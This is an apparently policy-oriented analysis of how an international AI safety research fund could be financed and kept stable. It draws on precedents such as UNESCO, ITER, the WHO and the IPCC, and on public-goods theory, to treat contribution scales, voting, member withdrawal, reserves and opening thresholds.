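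The oil levy also limited its dependence on one country. When the IOPC's Supplementary Fund, which offers extra compensation, first charged its members in 2006, companies in Japan had received 31.64 per cent of the oil. A transitional rule capped the share paid by any one country's companies at 20 per cent, so the Japanese companies paid about £0.0011 per tonne and everyone else about £0.0020. The rule ended in 2010, once the members' combined oil receipts had passed a billion tonnes a year. An AI fund could similarly cap the American share at first and let the cap lapse as more countries with large computing capacity joined.

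Each member would have to pass a law to collect the levy. Congress would have to approve a levy on chip owners, because the companies with the most chips are American. One way round this is to copy the oil funds, which charge whoever receives the oil, wherever it came from. Britain, Germany and Japan could charge American companies on the AI services they sell there. The US government would probably see this as a tax on American technology. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

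In 2019, the shipowners' association Intercargo and other industry groups proposed a levy on ships to fund research on low-carbon and zero-carbon shipping (Intercargo 2019). Ships would pay $2 for each tonne of fuel they burned, according to *Comprehensive Impact Assessment on States*, a document on the website of Japan's transport ministry (MLIT). The levy would raise about $5 billion over the life of the research programme. Several governments wanted a full assessment of how it would affect states before they would support it, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) never adopted the plan.

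### Would the largest payers want more votes?

Members of Intelsat, the organisation that ran a shared network of communications satellites from the 1960s, paid and voted according to use. Under its founding agreement, INTELSAT (1971), each member state or its telephone authority held an investment share equal to its percentage of total satellite use, with a small minimum even for members that used none. Votes on the board of governors followed that share, counting mainly international traffic. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and the board divided any excess equally among the others.

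Intelsat's members were investors who received compensation for the use of their capital, and those who paid most also used the satellites most. A safety fund would publish its results for everyone and pay no return, so there is less reason in principle to give larger contributors more votes. They could still push hard for them. *An international project to develop AGI*, a working note from the research group Forethought, applies Intelsat's model to an international project to build AI that could do nearly all economically useful work. It gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes, assuming that Washington would not accept less influence. The note concerns building such systems, not safety research, and its author does not plan to take the idea further. But a government asked for $43 million out of $100 million might well make a similar demand.

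Industry-based dues do not always bring extra votes. The large flag states each have one vote on the IMO's pollution rules, the same as a country with no ships. The IMO does bar members more than a year behind on their dues from voting or standing in elections to its council. In late 2025, 49 members were in arrears. The IMO decided that the bar did not apply to Russia, which said that sanctions had stopped its payments from reaching the IMO's British bank accounts. A fund with both American and Chinese members would need a rule in advance for payments blocked by sanctions.

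If votes in the example fund were proportional to payments, the AI component would change who could block a decision. Suppose important decisions needed two thirds of the votes. On the income scale, the United States would have 31.5 per cent, slightly too little to block a decision alone. With the computing-power blend, it would have 43 per cent, or 40 per cent under Intelsat's limit, and either share would be enough.

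Intelsat had a second voting rule that could prevent this. Its board could also pass a measure if all but three governors agreed, whatever their share of the votes. With eleven members, eight could overrule the United States and two allies. Washington might not accept that while paying nearly half the budget.

The founders could offer weighted votes on the budget and the scale of contributions, and leave the choice of projects to an independent scientific panel. The largest contributor would then have a say over how much it paid, as a finance ministry could reasonably ask, but no vote on whether, for example, a team in Toronto could study an American model.

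## What happened when a large member stopped paying

A government that dislikes its bill, or the research it pays for, can refuse to join a fund (abstention), leave it (withdrawal), or stay a member but stop paying (non-payment). Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which has done something close to each of these at international scientific bodies. China's record consists mainly of late payments.

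### What each absence does to a budget

If the example fund keeps a 22 per cent ceiling, the United States would owe $22 million of the $100 million. If the United States never joins, the other ten members know this before they vote on a budget, and they can either plan to spend $78 million or each pay 28 per cent more to keep the full programme.

Members usually give notice before they withdraw. Under the constitution of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, a member that gives notice leaves at the end of the following year and owes dues until then. If it pays those dues, the budget already voted is safe, and the other members have at least a year to plan the next one.

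Non-payment does the most damage to a voted budget. The member keeps its 22 per cent share of the assessment scale, so the budget is fully funded on paper and the other members have no vacant share to take over. On a $100 million budget, the fund receives $78 million in cash and is owed $22 million by a government that isn't paying.

Governments also stop paying and leave. The United States stopped paying UNESCO seven years before it left, and it left the World Health Organization (WHO) without paying the dues for its year of notice.

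### UNESCO after 2011

On 31 October 2011 UNESCO's members admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. Two American laws forbid payments to UN bodies that do this. The Obama administration opposed the admission but wanted to stay in UNESCO and keep paying, so it asked Congress for a waiver, which Congress never passed. *The United Nations Educational, Scientific, and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*, a January 2014 briefing by the Congressional Research Service, covers this history. The United States therefore became UNESCO's largest debtor because of a vote that had nothing to do with UNESCO's programmes.

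The United States owed 22 per cent of UNESCO's regular budget, and its payment for 2011 was due that November. UNESCO was $72 million short by the end of the year. It suspended some activities and started no new projects for the rest of 2011, according to Devex's *UNESCO struggles to address major funding shortfall* (2011).

UNESCO cut its next budget, for 2012 and 2013, by 29 per cent, from $653 million to $465 million. The cut was about $44 million more than the American dues for those two years, which were about $144 million. UNESCO also still had to cover the 2011 gap, Israel had stopped paying too, and some other members began to pay late or not at all.

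Much of the saving came from jobs that UNESCO left empty. It did not fill 336 posts, about 15 per cent of its workforce, according to the news site Skift. It also cut staff travel by 73 per cent and spending on consultants by 70 per cent, and abolished more than 40 posts.

UNESCO's director-general, Irina Bokova, opened an emergency fund for gifts from governments, institutions and individuals. Saudi Arabia and Norway gave $20 million each (Bach, 2012, *Own goal for the USA?*). By late 2012 the fund had $69 million, nearly half of the roughly $144 million in unpaid American dues for 2011 and 2012. By late 2013 it had $75.1 million, only about $6 million more, while another $72 million in American dues had gone unpaid. Bokova herself said that such gifts were no long-term solution.

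The penalty for not paying took effect after two years. In November 2013 the United States lost its vote in the General Conference, where all members decide the programme and budget. It kept its seat and its vote on the 58-member Executive Board, which carries out that programme.

The first Trump administration gave notice in 2017, and the United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018, which stopped its debt from growing. The $619 million it owed when it came back is about $77 million for each of the eight years from 2011 to 2018, with nothing for the years outside. After the withdrawal, the remaining members could set a budget that only they had to pay. By 2020 China was the largest contributor to the regular budget, according to *Here We Go Again*, an analysis from IGCC, a University of California institute.

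| Two-year regular budget | Amount | Position of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | $653m | Member; stopped paying in the last months |
| 2012–13 | $653m planned, $465m after cuts | Member, not paying |
| 2022–23 | $534.6m | Not a member |
| 2024–25 | $685.4m proposed | Member again, owing $150.8m |

The Biden administration rejoined UNESCO in 2023 and promised to pay the whole debt. Members voted 132 to 10 to readmit the United States, with China and Russia among those opposed (The Vibes, *US to pay US$619 mil to rejoin Unesco*, 2023). UNESCO's *Draft Programme and Budget for 2024-2025* (2023) proposed keeping the other members' dues unchanged, so all the American money would fund extra work.

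That brought the budget above its 2010–11 level for the first time in the table, twelve years after the payments stopped. American consumer prices had risen by about 35 per cent in between, so the budget was still more than a fifth smaller in real terms.

In July 2025 the second Trump administration gave notice that the United States would leave UNESCO again. This third departure takes effect at the end of December 2026. UNESCO now depends less on the American contribution, which is 8 per cent of its total budget, because gifts from governments and private donors have grown, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from educational and cultural agency* (2025). Audrey Azoulay, then director-general, said that UNESCO was "better protected in financial terms". The Brussels Times' *UNESCO had expected US withdrawal, but still regrets it* reported that she also expected the exit to affect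 UNESCO's work or force it to look for other money.

The 8 per cent figure may understate dependence on the United States, which still owes 22 per cent of the regular budget. That budget pays for core staff and offices, while donors often earmark voluntary money. A gift for a named heritage site doesn't replace the salary of the person who runs the programme. A safety fund could likewise reduce its apparent dependence on one government by collecting earmarked gifts, and still be unable to pay its own reviewers if that government left.

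UNESCO had already been through a longer US absence. The Reagan administration gave notice in December 1983, complaining of political bias, hostility to a free press and poor management, and the United States stayed out for nearly nineteen years, from the end of 1984 until October 2003. Many observers credit UNESCO with successful reforms in those years, and some experts say it carried on many of its activities. It is impossible to tell from one organisation whether the lost money caused the reforms.

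### ITER, 1998 to 2003

The United States was designing the ITER fusion experiment with the European Union, Japan and Russia, but left before the partners had committed money to build it. By 1998, when the engineering design was nearly complete, the projected cost had passed $8 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics. Physics Today puts the estimate at $10 billion.

Congress ordered the Department of Energy to pull out of ITER. The United States stayed in some of the technology projects until mid-1999, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, which may be why Physics World's *US rejoins ITER negotiations* (2003) dates the exit to that year. The United States had helped pay for the design but refused to enter the construction phase, so its exit was closer to abstention than to non-payment, and no construction budget collapsed.

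The other three partners redesigned the reactor to cost about half as much, according to the American broadcaster VOA, rather than replace the American money. They finished most of that work by mid-2001. The lower cost helps explain why they could go on. Four partners splitting $10 billion equally would each have paid $2.5 billion, while three splitting $5 billion equally would each pay about $1.7 billion.

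They gave up some of the machine's technical aims, though the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, described the reduction as slight. Construction also slipped by several years.

The American exit contributed to the redesign, but ITER's council had already decided to look for savings because several partners were short of money. Canada, which had taken part through the European team, became involved in its own right in 2001 by offering a site near Toronto. AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003) reports that Spencer Abraham, the US energy secretary, announced in January 2003 that the United States would rejoin the negotiations.

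The United States rejoined ITER after about five years and contributed more than $2.9 billion between 2007 and 2023. But later cost increases erased the saving from the smaller reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* lists two increases of $5.2 billion each, adjusted for inflation, in 2016 and 2024. The partners may have been too optimistic about the smaller reactor partly because a low estimate made it easier for governments to stay or return.

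A research fund could shrink more easily than a reactor because it can drop a third of its projects without redesigning the others. ITER's partners had to redesign the whole machine.

### The World Health Organization

President Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States would leave the WHO, and the departure took effect a year later. The United States left about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid. A notice period is supposed to prevent a member from leaving with dues unpaid, but the WHO lost the money as soon as he announced the departure. The year of notice gave it time to plan cuts but no American income to soften them.

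In May 2025 the WHO's remaining members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21 per cent below the $5.3 billion first proposed. They also raised their own dues by a fifth, but this filled only a small part of the gap, because dues pay for a minority of the WHO's work and most of the lost American money had been voluntary. The WHO planned to cut its workforce by nearly a quarter by mid-2026. Other large donors were also reducing aid, so the United States was only partly responsible for these cuts.

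### The list of January 2026

In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the UN. Most of the 31 get their funds from the UN's regular budget, according to the UN's spokesman in UNN's *US withdrawal from dozens of international organizations*. The United States still owes dues to that budget, so the announcement affected these bodies' funding less than it seemed to.

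A country therefore still owes its share of such a body's cost after leaving it. The $725 million that the United States paid towards the regular budget in September helped to fund bodies it had said it was leaving. It could deduct their cost from its payments, but the unpaid amount would add to its debt. A safety fund inside the UN's regular budget would have the same protection, because the United States would owe 22 per cent of its cost even if the American government denounced it.

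The list also includes the IPCC, the climate-science panel, whose voluntary trust fund has no such protection. The United States had stopped its contributions of about $2 million a year once before, in 2017. President Macron told that year's climate summit that Europe would make up the difference, and Britain doubled its contribution. The sum was small enough that a few governments could replace it almost at once.

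Losing American staff was harder. In February 2025 American officials did not attend an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, and NASA cancelled a contract for people who supported one of the panel's three working groups, which an American scientist co-chaired. The panel's work continued. Washington had already pulled back so far that its January 2026 announcement probably cost the IPCC little more money, but the announcement did put American government scientists' future work for the panel in doubt.

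Seconded American staff and donated computing time would expose a safety fund in the same way. Neither appears in its accounts as income, so its budget could still look balanced when the US government withdrew them.

### When China pays late

There is less evidence on China. It concerns late dues, mostly at the UN, and none of the four cases shows what happens when China leaves.

China paid its UN dues two months late in 2021 and ten months late in 2024, according to a Financial Times analysis reported by Firstpost. It still owed $281 million in the second week of December 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Funding Uncertainty Threatens Rights Investigations* (2024). The last instalment arrived on 27 December. In 2025 China paid more than $685 million at the end of October, according to Global Issues' *The Biggest Single Contributor to the UN Budget* (2025). Its 2026 payment came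 earlier still, on 1 September.

China's payments by the end of 2024 left no loss in the UN's accounts for that year, but their lateness did damage earlier. While China and the United States were both in arrears, the UN borrowed from its reserves in September and October, and from the leftover cash of closed war-crimes tribunals in November and December. United Nations' *Regular Budget Collections Trailing Expectations, UN Controller Tells Fifth Committee* (2025) reports that large receipts in late December then refilled some of those reserves.

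The following spring the UN aimed to spend about $600 million less than its budget until it was sure it would have enough cash. At the end of April 2025 China owed $597 million and the United States about $1.5 billion. The United States was the main reason for the caution, but a manager who can't tell whether $597 million will come in May or December has to treat it as missing in May. Money that arrives at the end of October is also too late to hire anyone for that year.

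The reserve the example fund needed would depend heavily on when China paid its $22 million share. If every other member paid in January, their $78 million would last until about 10 October. If China paid on 1 September, the fund would need no reserve. If it paid on 27 December, the fund would need about $21 million, almost the whole of China's share.

### How much other donors make up

A simple measure of compensation is the extra money other donors give divided by the money the departing donor withdraws. A rate of 100 per cent means the organisation loses no money. The table applies this measure to two of the cases above and to the Global Fund's latest pledging round, where the United States reduced its pledge but remained a donor.

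| Case | Fall in American money | Change in other donors' money | Compensation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2017 | about $2m a year | Promises to cover the loss | about 100%, if donors kept them |
| UNESCO, 2011–13 | about $216m | +$75m | 35% |
| Global Fund, 2022 round to 2025 round | $1.4bn | −$1.7bn | below zero |

The rate falls as the sum grows, as one would expect, because a minister can find $1 million in an existing budget, while $100 million needs a decision by the whole government. But three cases cannot establish a rule, and the figures have problems. Some of the gifts to UNESCO's emergency fund may have replaced gifts that the same governments would have made anyway, in which case the true rate was below 35 per cent. The other donors to the Global Fund were probably not reacting to the United States, since many were cutting aid at the same time for domestic reasons.

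A proper statistical estimate would track the other donors' payments to many organisations before and after a large member left, and compare them with payments to similar organisations that lost no members. Even that comparison would be flawed, because governments tend to leave bodies that other members also have complaints about, as at ITER, where the partners already wanted a cheaper design. If the other donors replaced little of the lost money, the organisation's existing troubles could be the reason.

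Economic theory doesn't settle the matter either. In the earlier example of four states, a departure gives the others no reason to pay more, because the value of the next $10 million of research hasn't changed. If the first projects are the most valuable, some of them lose their funding when a member leaves, so an extra dollar is worth more. The others then have a reason to pay more, but they would be unlikely to replace the whole sum, because each would prefer that another member paid.

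It looks optimistic to plan on others replacing 35 per cent of the lost money, as they did at UNESCO. If the United States stopped paying its $22 million to the example fund and the others made up 35 per cent of the loss, the fund would receive $85.7 million. After paying the $66.7 million due on earlier grants, it could sign $57 million of new three-year grants, compared with $34 million if nobody helped and $100 million in a normal year. If the gifts then dried up, as they did at UNESCO, the fund would have to make a second round of cuts a year later.

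UNESCO could also leave hundreds of jobs empty, and ITER's partners could shrink a finished design. These organisations had buildings, long-serving staff and member governments with delegations and national programmes to protect, which probably made it easier to raise emergency money. A fund that opens without the United States has none of these advantages, but it also has no old grants to honour, so it can match its first call for proposals to the money in its account. It is harder to know whether Japan or Germany would sign at all. UNESCO's history doesn't help here, because its other members had already joined when the American money stopped.

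## Rules for a fund without the United States or China

Japan and Germany would be the largest contributors to a fund that opened without the United States and China, so their finance ministries will want to know how long those two countries are likely to stay out. The US and Chinese governments are willing to discuss AI safety, but each prefers forums it leads or bilateral talks with the other, and neither has offered money for research that a wider group would direct.

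### American and Chinese positions in late 2026

The United States belongs to NAAIMES. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American institute founded the network and participates partly to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The institute is therefore unlikely to bring China in.

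President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. He also promised to oppose global taxes, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026), and he would probably count a levy on chip owners as one. But the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI went to the UN that week to ask for the oversight he had rejected, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. A fund that only gave grants would be harder to describe as a scheme for control, which is a good reason to keep regulation out of its mandate.

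Washington has put more effort into Pax Silica, a coalition it started in late 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting the technology and infrastructure for advanced AI, according to Anews. Five of the partners are in the example fund: Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The signatories will set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security, but announced no joint research budget.

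China's network of AI safety bodies, the China AI Safety and Development Association, links existing laboratories and universities and has no seat in NAAIMES. China's larger diplomatic project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

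WAICO's main purpose is to help developing countries obtain and use AI, though its plans include joint research. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. It says the leadership is still unsettled and does not mention a scale of dues. Of the example fund's members, only China and Kenya have joined WAICO, and Kenya is the only state that belongs to both WAICO and NAAIMES. Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, relaying a Brussels newsletter, reports that China has also invited the European Commission to join. China would probably find a fund easier to join if developing countries helped to run it, and harder if NAAIMES did.

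The two powers also talk to each other. In September 2026 they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said it would cover good practice in testing advanced models and a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. At their Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. They did agree that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI.

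None of this commits the United States or China to pay for joint research. Founders should plan for several years without either country and avoid rules that would exclude either one.

### The bill for those who remain

The remaining members can keep paying what they would have paid in an eleven-member fund and accept a smaller budget, or raise their contributions to keep the budget at $100 million. The first table shows the smaller budget under the income scale, which is rescaled from the UN's, and under two AI-activity scales. One is the blend that gives computing power a quarter of the weight, and the other uses computing power alone.

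| Missing member | Budget on the income scale | Budget on the 75/25 blend | Budget on computing power alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $68.5m | $57.0m | $22.4m |
| China | $71.4m | $75.8m | $89.2m |
| Both | $39.9m | $32.8m | $11.6m |

The second table shows each bill, in millions of dollars, if the remaining members keep the full budget.

| State | All eleven, income | US out, income | China out, income | US out, blend | China out, blend | Both out, either scale |
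|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.5 | n/a | 44.1 | n/a | 56.7 | n/a |
| China | 28.6 | 41.7 | n/a | 42.4 | n/a | n/a |
| Japan | 9.9 | 14.5 | 13.9 | 14.3 | 10.8 | 24.8 |
| Germany | 8.1 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 8.8 | 20.4 |
| United Kingdom | 5.7 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 6.2 | 14.3 |
| France | 5.5 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 13.8 |
| Canada | 3.6 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 9.1 |
| South Korea | 3.4 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
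| Australia | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| Singapore | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Kenya | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

If neither the United States nor China joins, the two scales give the other nine members the same bills, because those members' shares of computing power are estimated from the UN scale. The founders would therefore gain nothing by negotiating an AI component before either country joined.

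Without one of the two powers, the fund would depend more on the other. Without the United States, China would pay 42 per cent of the budget. Without China, the United States would pay 44 per cent on the income scale and 57 per cent on the blend. In a fund without either, Japan would be the largest payer, with about 25 per cent. That fund would have to be smaller or charge its members more, but it would depend less on any one government.

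The nine can afford the full $100 million. Britain's $14.3 million would be less than a tenth of the £120 million it allocated to its own institute in October 2026. More members would lower each country's share. Italy, Spain and the Netherlands together pay about 6 per cent of the UN's regular budget, and if they joined, Japan's bill would fall from $24.8 million to about $20 million. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the September call for control of frontier models as a promising sign that such middle powers are learning to coordinate.

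### Promises that depend on other promises

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), by the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, explains why large allies tend to pay more than their share. Each ally buys defence until another dollar of defence is worth less than a dollar to it. The largest ally values defence most and buys the most, which leaves the smaller ones with nearly enough already. In 1964, richer NATO members generally spent a larger fraction of their income on defence, as the theory predicts. Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that allies instead split the cost of every additional unit by agreed percentages.

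A fixed scale does this, but less effectively when the large contributors are missing. Each extra dollar of research costs Japan 10 cents in the fund of eleven and 25 cents without the United States and China. Japan could therefore vote for a smaller programme even if it valued the research as much as before. The nine remaining members would probably settle on a budget closer to $40 million than to $100 million.

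In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett looked for agreements that hold without anyone to enforce them because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In the earlier example, where a $10 million contribution brings each of four states $4 million, three payers each come out $2 million ahead. If one left, the other two would each lose $2 million by continuing to pay, so they would stop, and the one that left would get nothing. All three therefore stay. The fourth state gets $12 million without paying and would net only $6 million if it paid, so it stays out.

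The stable group has the fewest members for which each member's benefits exceed its cost. With eleven states, and a benefit of $9 million to every state from each contribution, that group has two members. Both would gain $8 million, while full participation would give every state $89 million. Barrett's theory therefore predicts the fewest contributors where cooperation would be worth most.

A treaty can encourage more states to join by taking effect only if they do. If the four states agree that none pays unless all do, any state that refuses would lose the $6 million it would gain from full participation. But the threat is weak because, once one state has refused, the other three would each gain $2 million by going ahead rather than abandoning the project, and the state that refused knows this.

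*Provision of Public Goods* (1989), by Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman, analyzes a scheme in which people offer money towards a project with a known cost and get it back if the offers fall short. Suppose a fund needs $40 million, other states have offered $34 million, and the fund is worth $8 million to Canada. Canada gains $2 million by offering the missing $6 million and nothing by offering less. Bagnoli and Lipman showed that, once implausible outcomes are set aside, the offers exactly cover the cost. They assume that everyone knows what the project is worth to everyone else, and their result does not determine how much each contributor pays. Governments would still bargain over their shares, and each would be tempted to understate what the research is worth to it.

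### Thresholds and refunds in the laboratory

Mark Isaac, David Schmidtz and James Walker tested thresholds with real money in *The Assurance Problem in a Laboratory Market* (1989). Each member of a group of four received 62 tokens to keep or put into a joint account, which paid out to everyone only if it reached a threshold of 108, 216 or all 248 tokens. In some versions, players got their tokens back if the group fell short. The refund helped most when the threshold was high, because players no longer feared paying for nothing. It did not stop what the three called cheap riding, in which players wanted the group to succeed but tried to leave most of the cost to others.

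Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) ran an experiment with stakes that resembled a shared danger. Six students each received €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If not, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it all, depending on the version.

| Chance of losing everything | Expected money left if the group succeeds and each pays €20 | Expected money left if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
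|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Half the groups failed even when paying was five times better than doing nothing. Governments that think the risk from AI is small would resemble the groups in the last row, and no refund rule would persuade them to pay.

Uncertainty about the target makes cooperation harder. When Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) told players in an experiment only the range in which a dangerous threshold lay, cooperation collapsed. Nobody knows how much safety research is enough, but founders can avoid this uncertainty by writing an exact opening threshold into the agreement. The experiment is only a rough guide, because its players were students playing for small sums, while finance ministries can negotiate for months and sign contracts.

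### Opening the fund

The threshold for starting the fund should be an amount of money, with no list of states that must join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, can enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not, so the 1996 treaty is still not in force. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank that China proposed, needed ratification by ten states that together held half its capital, and it opened in January 2016 without the United States or Japan.

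The highest threshold that gives no founder a veto is the total of all the founders' bills minus the largest one. If the nine states owed what they would have paid in a fund of eleven, their bills would total $39.9 million. Subtracting Japan's bill of $9.9 million, the largest, gives a threshold of $30 million. The fund could then open without Japan if the other eight all signed.

Barrett's objection applies here too, since founders who had collected $29 million would be reluctant to hand it back. They could make the threat of refunds more credible by agreeing that if the fund has not reached $30 million within 18 months, each state gets its deposit back and the group runs a virtual common pot instead. Each government would then have another use for its money and less reason to ignore the deadline.

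Countries could also start paying into the fund before its treaty takes effect. The signatories of the nuclear test ban treaty set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996, two months after the treaty opened for signature. The Commission sets signatories' dues on an adapted UN scale, and a member more than a year behind loses its vote. It spends about $130 million a year and has built most of a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear tests. The United States and China have paid dues as signatories without ratifying the treaty.

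A safety fund could copy this arrangement. Governments would sign a short agreement that sets up a commission, adopts the scale and allows billing from the first day, while parliaments consider the treaty. The fund would not have to wait for ratification, but governments would still have to choose to sign. The United States and China signed the test ban treaty because they wanted a say in how the ban would work, but they have signed nothing comparable on AI safety research.

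UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, is working on a similar problem for a planned centre that would advise states on investment disputes. UNCITRAL's *Financing of the Advisory Centre* deals with the centre's funding and its statute's entry into force together. It calls for carefully structured contributions so that the poorest countries can take part. In May 2026, UNCITRAL (2026) still covered the size of contributions and the choice of headquarters. The founders of a safety fund should settle these points before asking for signatures.

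Matched pledges could raise the budget above the minimum. The Global Fund's limit on the American share works like a match, and the nine states could design their own. For example, each could promise its basic bill, $39.9 million in all, plus 50% more if the total, counting the extra payments, reaches $55 million. If all nine keep their promises, the fund gets $59.9 million.

Conditional promises to pay extra can stall because each state may wait for the rest to pay first. The trustee can solve this by checking all the promises together. It starts by assuming that every state pays the extra amount it promised, removes any promise whose condition isn't met, and repeats the check until no more promises are removed.

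A single condition for everyone also means that one state's refusal can cancel all the extra payments. If Japan refuses its extra $5 million, the total drops to $54.9 million, just short of the condition. The other eight then owe nothing extra either, and the fund is back at $39.9 million. A sliding match avoids this. For example, each state could add 50 cents for every dollar that the others together paid above their basic bills, up to a fixed limit.

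### Keeping it open

An open fund has to survive the loss of a member. Suppose it collects *G* in dues every year and signs new three-year grants worth *G*, paid in equal yearly instalments. If a member with a share *s* stops paying, the fund receives (1 − *s*)*G* that year and owes two thirds of *G* on older grants. It can honour them from current income as long as *s* is no more than a third, so a third is the highest safe cap on any member's share if the fund has no reserve. New grants fall to (1 − 3*s*)*G*, because the fund pays older grants first.

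| Share of the member that stops paying | New grants that year, with no reserve | Reserve needed for a smooth adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 0% of normal | 33.3% of a year's budget |
| 25% | 25% of normal | 25% |
| 20% | 40% of normal | 20% |
| 10% | 70% of normal | 10% |

The last column shows the reserve the fund would need to cut new grants only by the share of income it lost. If a member paying 20 per cent of a $100 million budget left, new grants would drop to $80 million. The fund would draw $13.3 million from its reserve in the first year and $6.7 million in the second, after which income and payments would match. The total drawn always equals one year's dues from the member that left, so a fund that could lose any one member should hold a reserve equal to its largest payer's annual dues.

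A low ceiling on each member's share reduces the reserve the fund needs, because it limits the shortfall if any one member stops paying. Without the United States and China, a 20 per cent ceiling would limit Japan and Germany to $20 million each of a $100 million budget and raise Britain's contribution from $14.3 million to $15.7 million. If the United States later joined under the same ceiling, it would pay $20 million, and losing its contribution would leave no larger a shortfall than losing Japan's.

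A new fund can build a reserve in its first two years because it collects contributions faster than it pays out grants. If it collects $40 million and signs $40 million of three-year grants each year, it pays out $13.3 million in the first year and $26.7 million in the second. At the end of the second year it holds $40 million in cash, enough to pay the rest of the grants it has signed. This works only if members pay in full from the start and the fund never credits the surplus back to them, which the UN once did.

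An exit payment would make a departing member cover its share of the grants the fund signed while it was a member. A member that provides 20 per cent of a $100 million budget would owe $20 million, paid over two years. Britain agreed to pay its share of the EU's outstanding commitments when it left, but it also wanted a trade deal. The United States left the WHO with dues unpaid, and a safety fund would have even less to bargain with than the WHO. A deposit would be more reliable. Each member would pay in one year's dues when it joined and get them back when it left, minus whatever it owed.

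Deposits double what members pay in the first year, so a hesitant government may stay out. American law also stops federal agencies from promising money that Congress has not yet appropriated. A sensible compromise would be to take deposits only from members that pay more than 10 per cent of the dues.

An endowment would make the fund fully independent of its members. The fund would invest a large sum and spend only the return. At a return of 4 per cent a year after inflation, spending $40 million a year would require an endowment of $1 billion, and spending $100 million would require $2.5 billion. Governments rarely contribute capital on that scale. The Crop Trust, an international body that supports seed banks, has raised only about $300 million in two decades, which would produce $12 million a year at the same rate.

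Safety research is also urgent, while an endowment keeps most of its money for later decades. A fund that spent all its capital over ten years could pay out $40 million a year from about $324 million. On the income scale, Germany's share would be a single payment of $66 million. This arrangement would suit large, unreliable donors best. A one-off gift from the United States or China would be worth more to the fund than a larger promise of annual payments, because neither government could withdraw it after an election or a diplomatic dispute.

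### Letting the absent powers take part

The fund could let non-members pay for individual projects. The United States might join a call on testing AI agents, or China might join a call on verification, without joining the fund. The International Energy Agency's energy programmes already allow this by attaching a separate annex to each piece of work.

This option would also tempt members to leave the core programme and pay only for what interests them. It should therefore be open only to states that have never been full members, and perhaps to former members after a waiting period of several years. Project partners should also pay towards the fund's running costs. With a 15 per cent charge, a country that put $10 million into a call would owe another $1.5 million. It would vote on the call's topic but not on the fund's budget.

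National law may forbid a government to mix its money with another government's. When Congress has funded the UN Population Fund, it has required the agency to keep the American money in a separate account and spend none of it in China. A clause that Congress has renewed since 2011 bars NASA from working bilaterally with China without special approval, though NASA can still join some multilateral projects.

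A safety fund could publish one call for proposals and use one scientific panel, but hold three accounts: the members' common pot, an American account and a Chinese account. The panel would rank all proposals by merit. The American account would pay for teams that American law allows it to support, the Chinese account would do the same under Chinese law, and the common pot would pay for everyone else. Where a law forbids joint projects, the fund could support an American team and a Chinese team working separately on the same question, using a published test method so that others could compare their results.

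The funding gaps that occur in a virtual common pot would return. The members' pot could fill some of them, up to a limit that would keep members from paying for American or Chinese researchers whose governments had contributed little.

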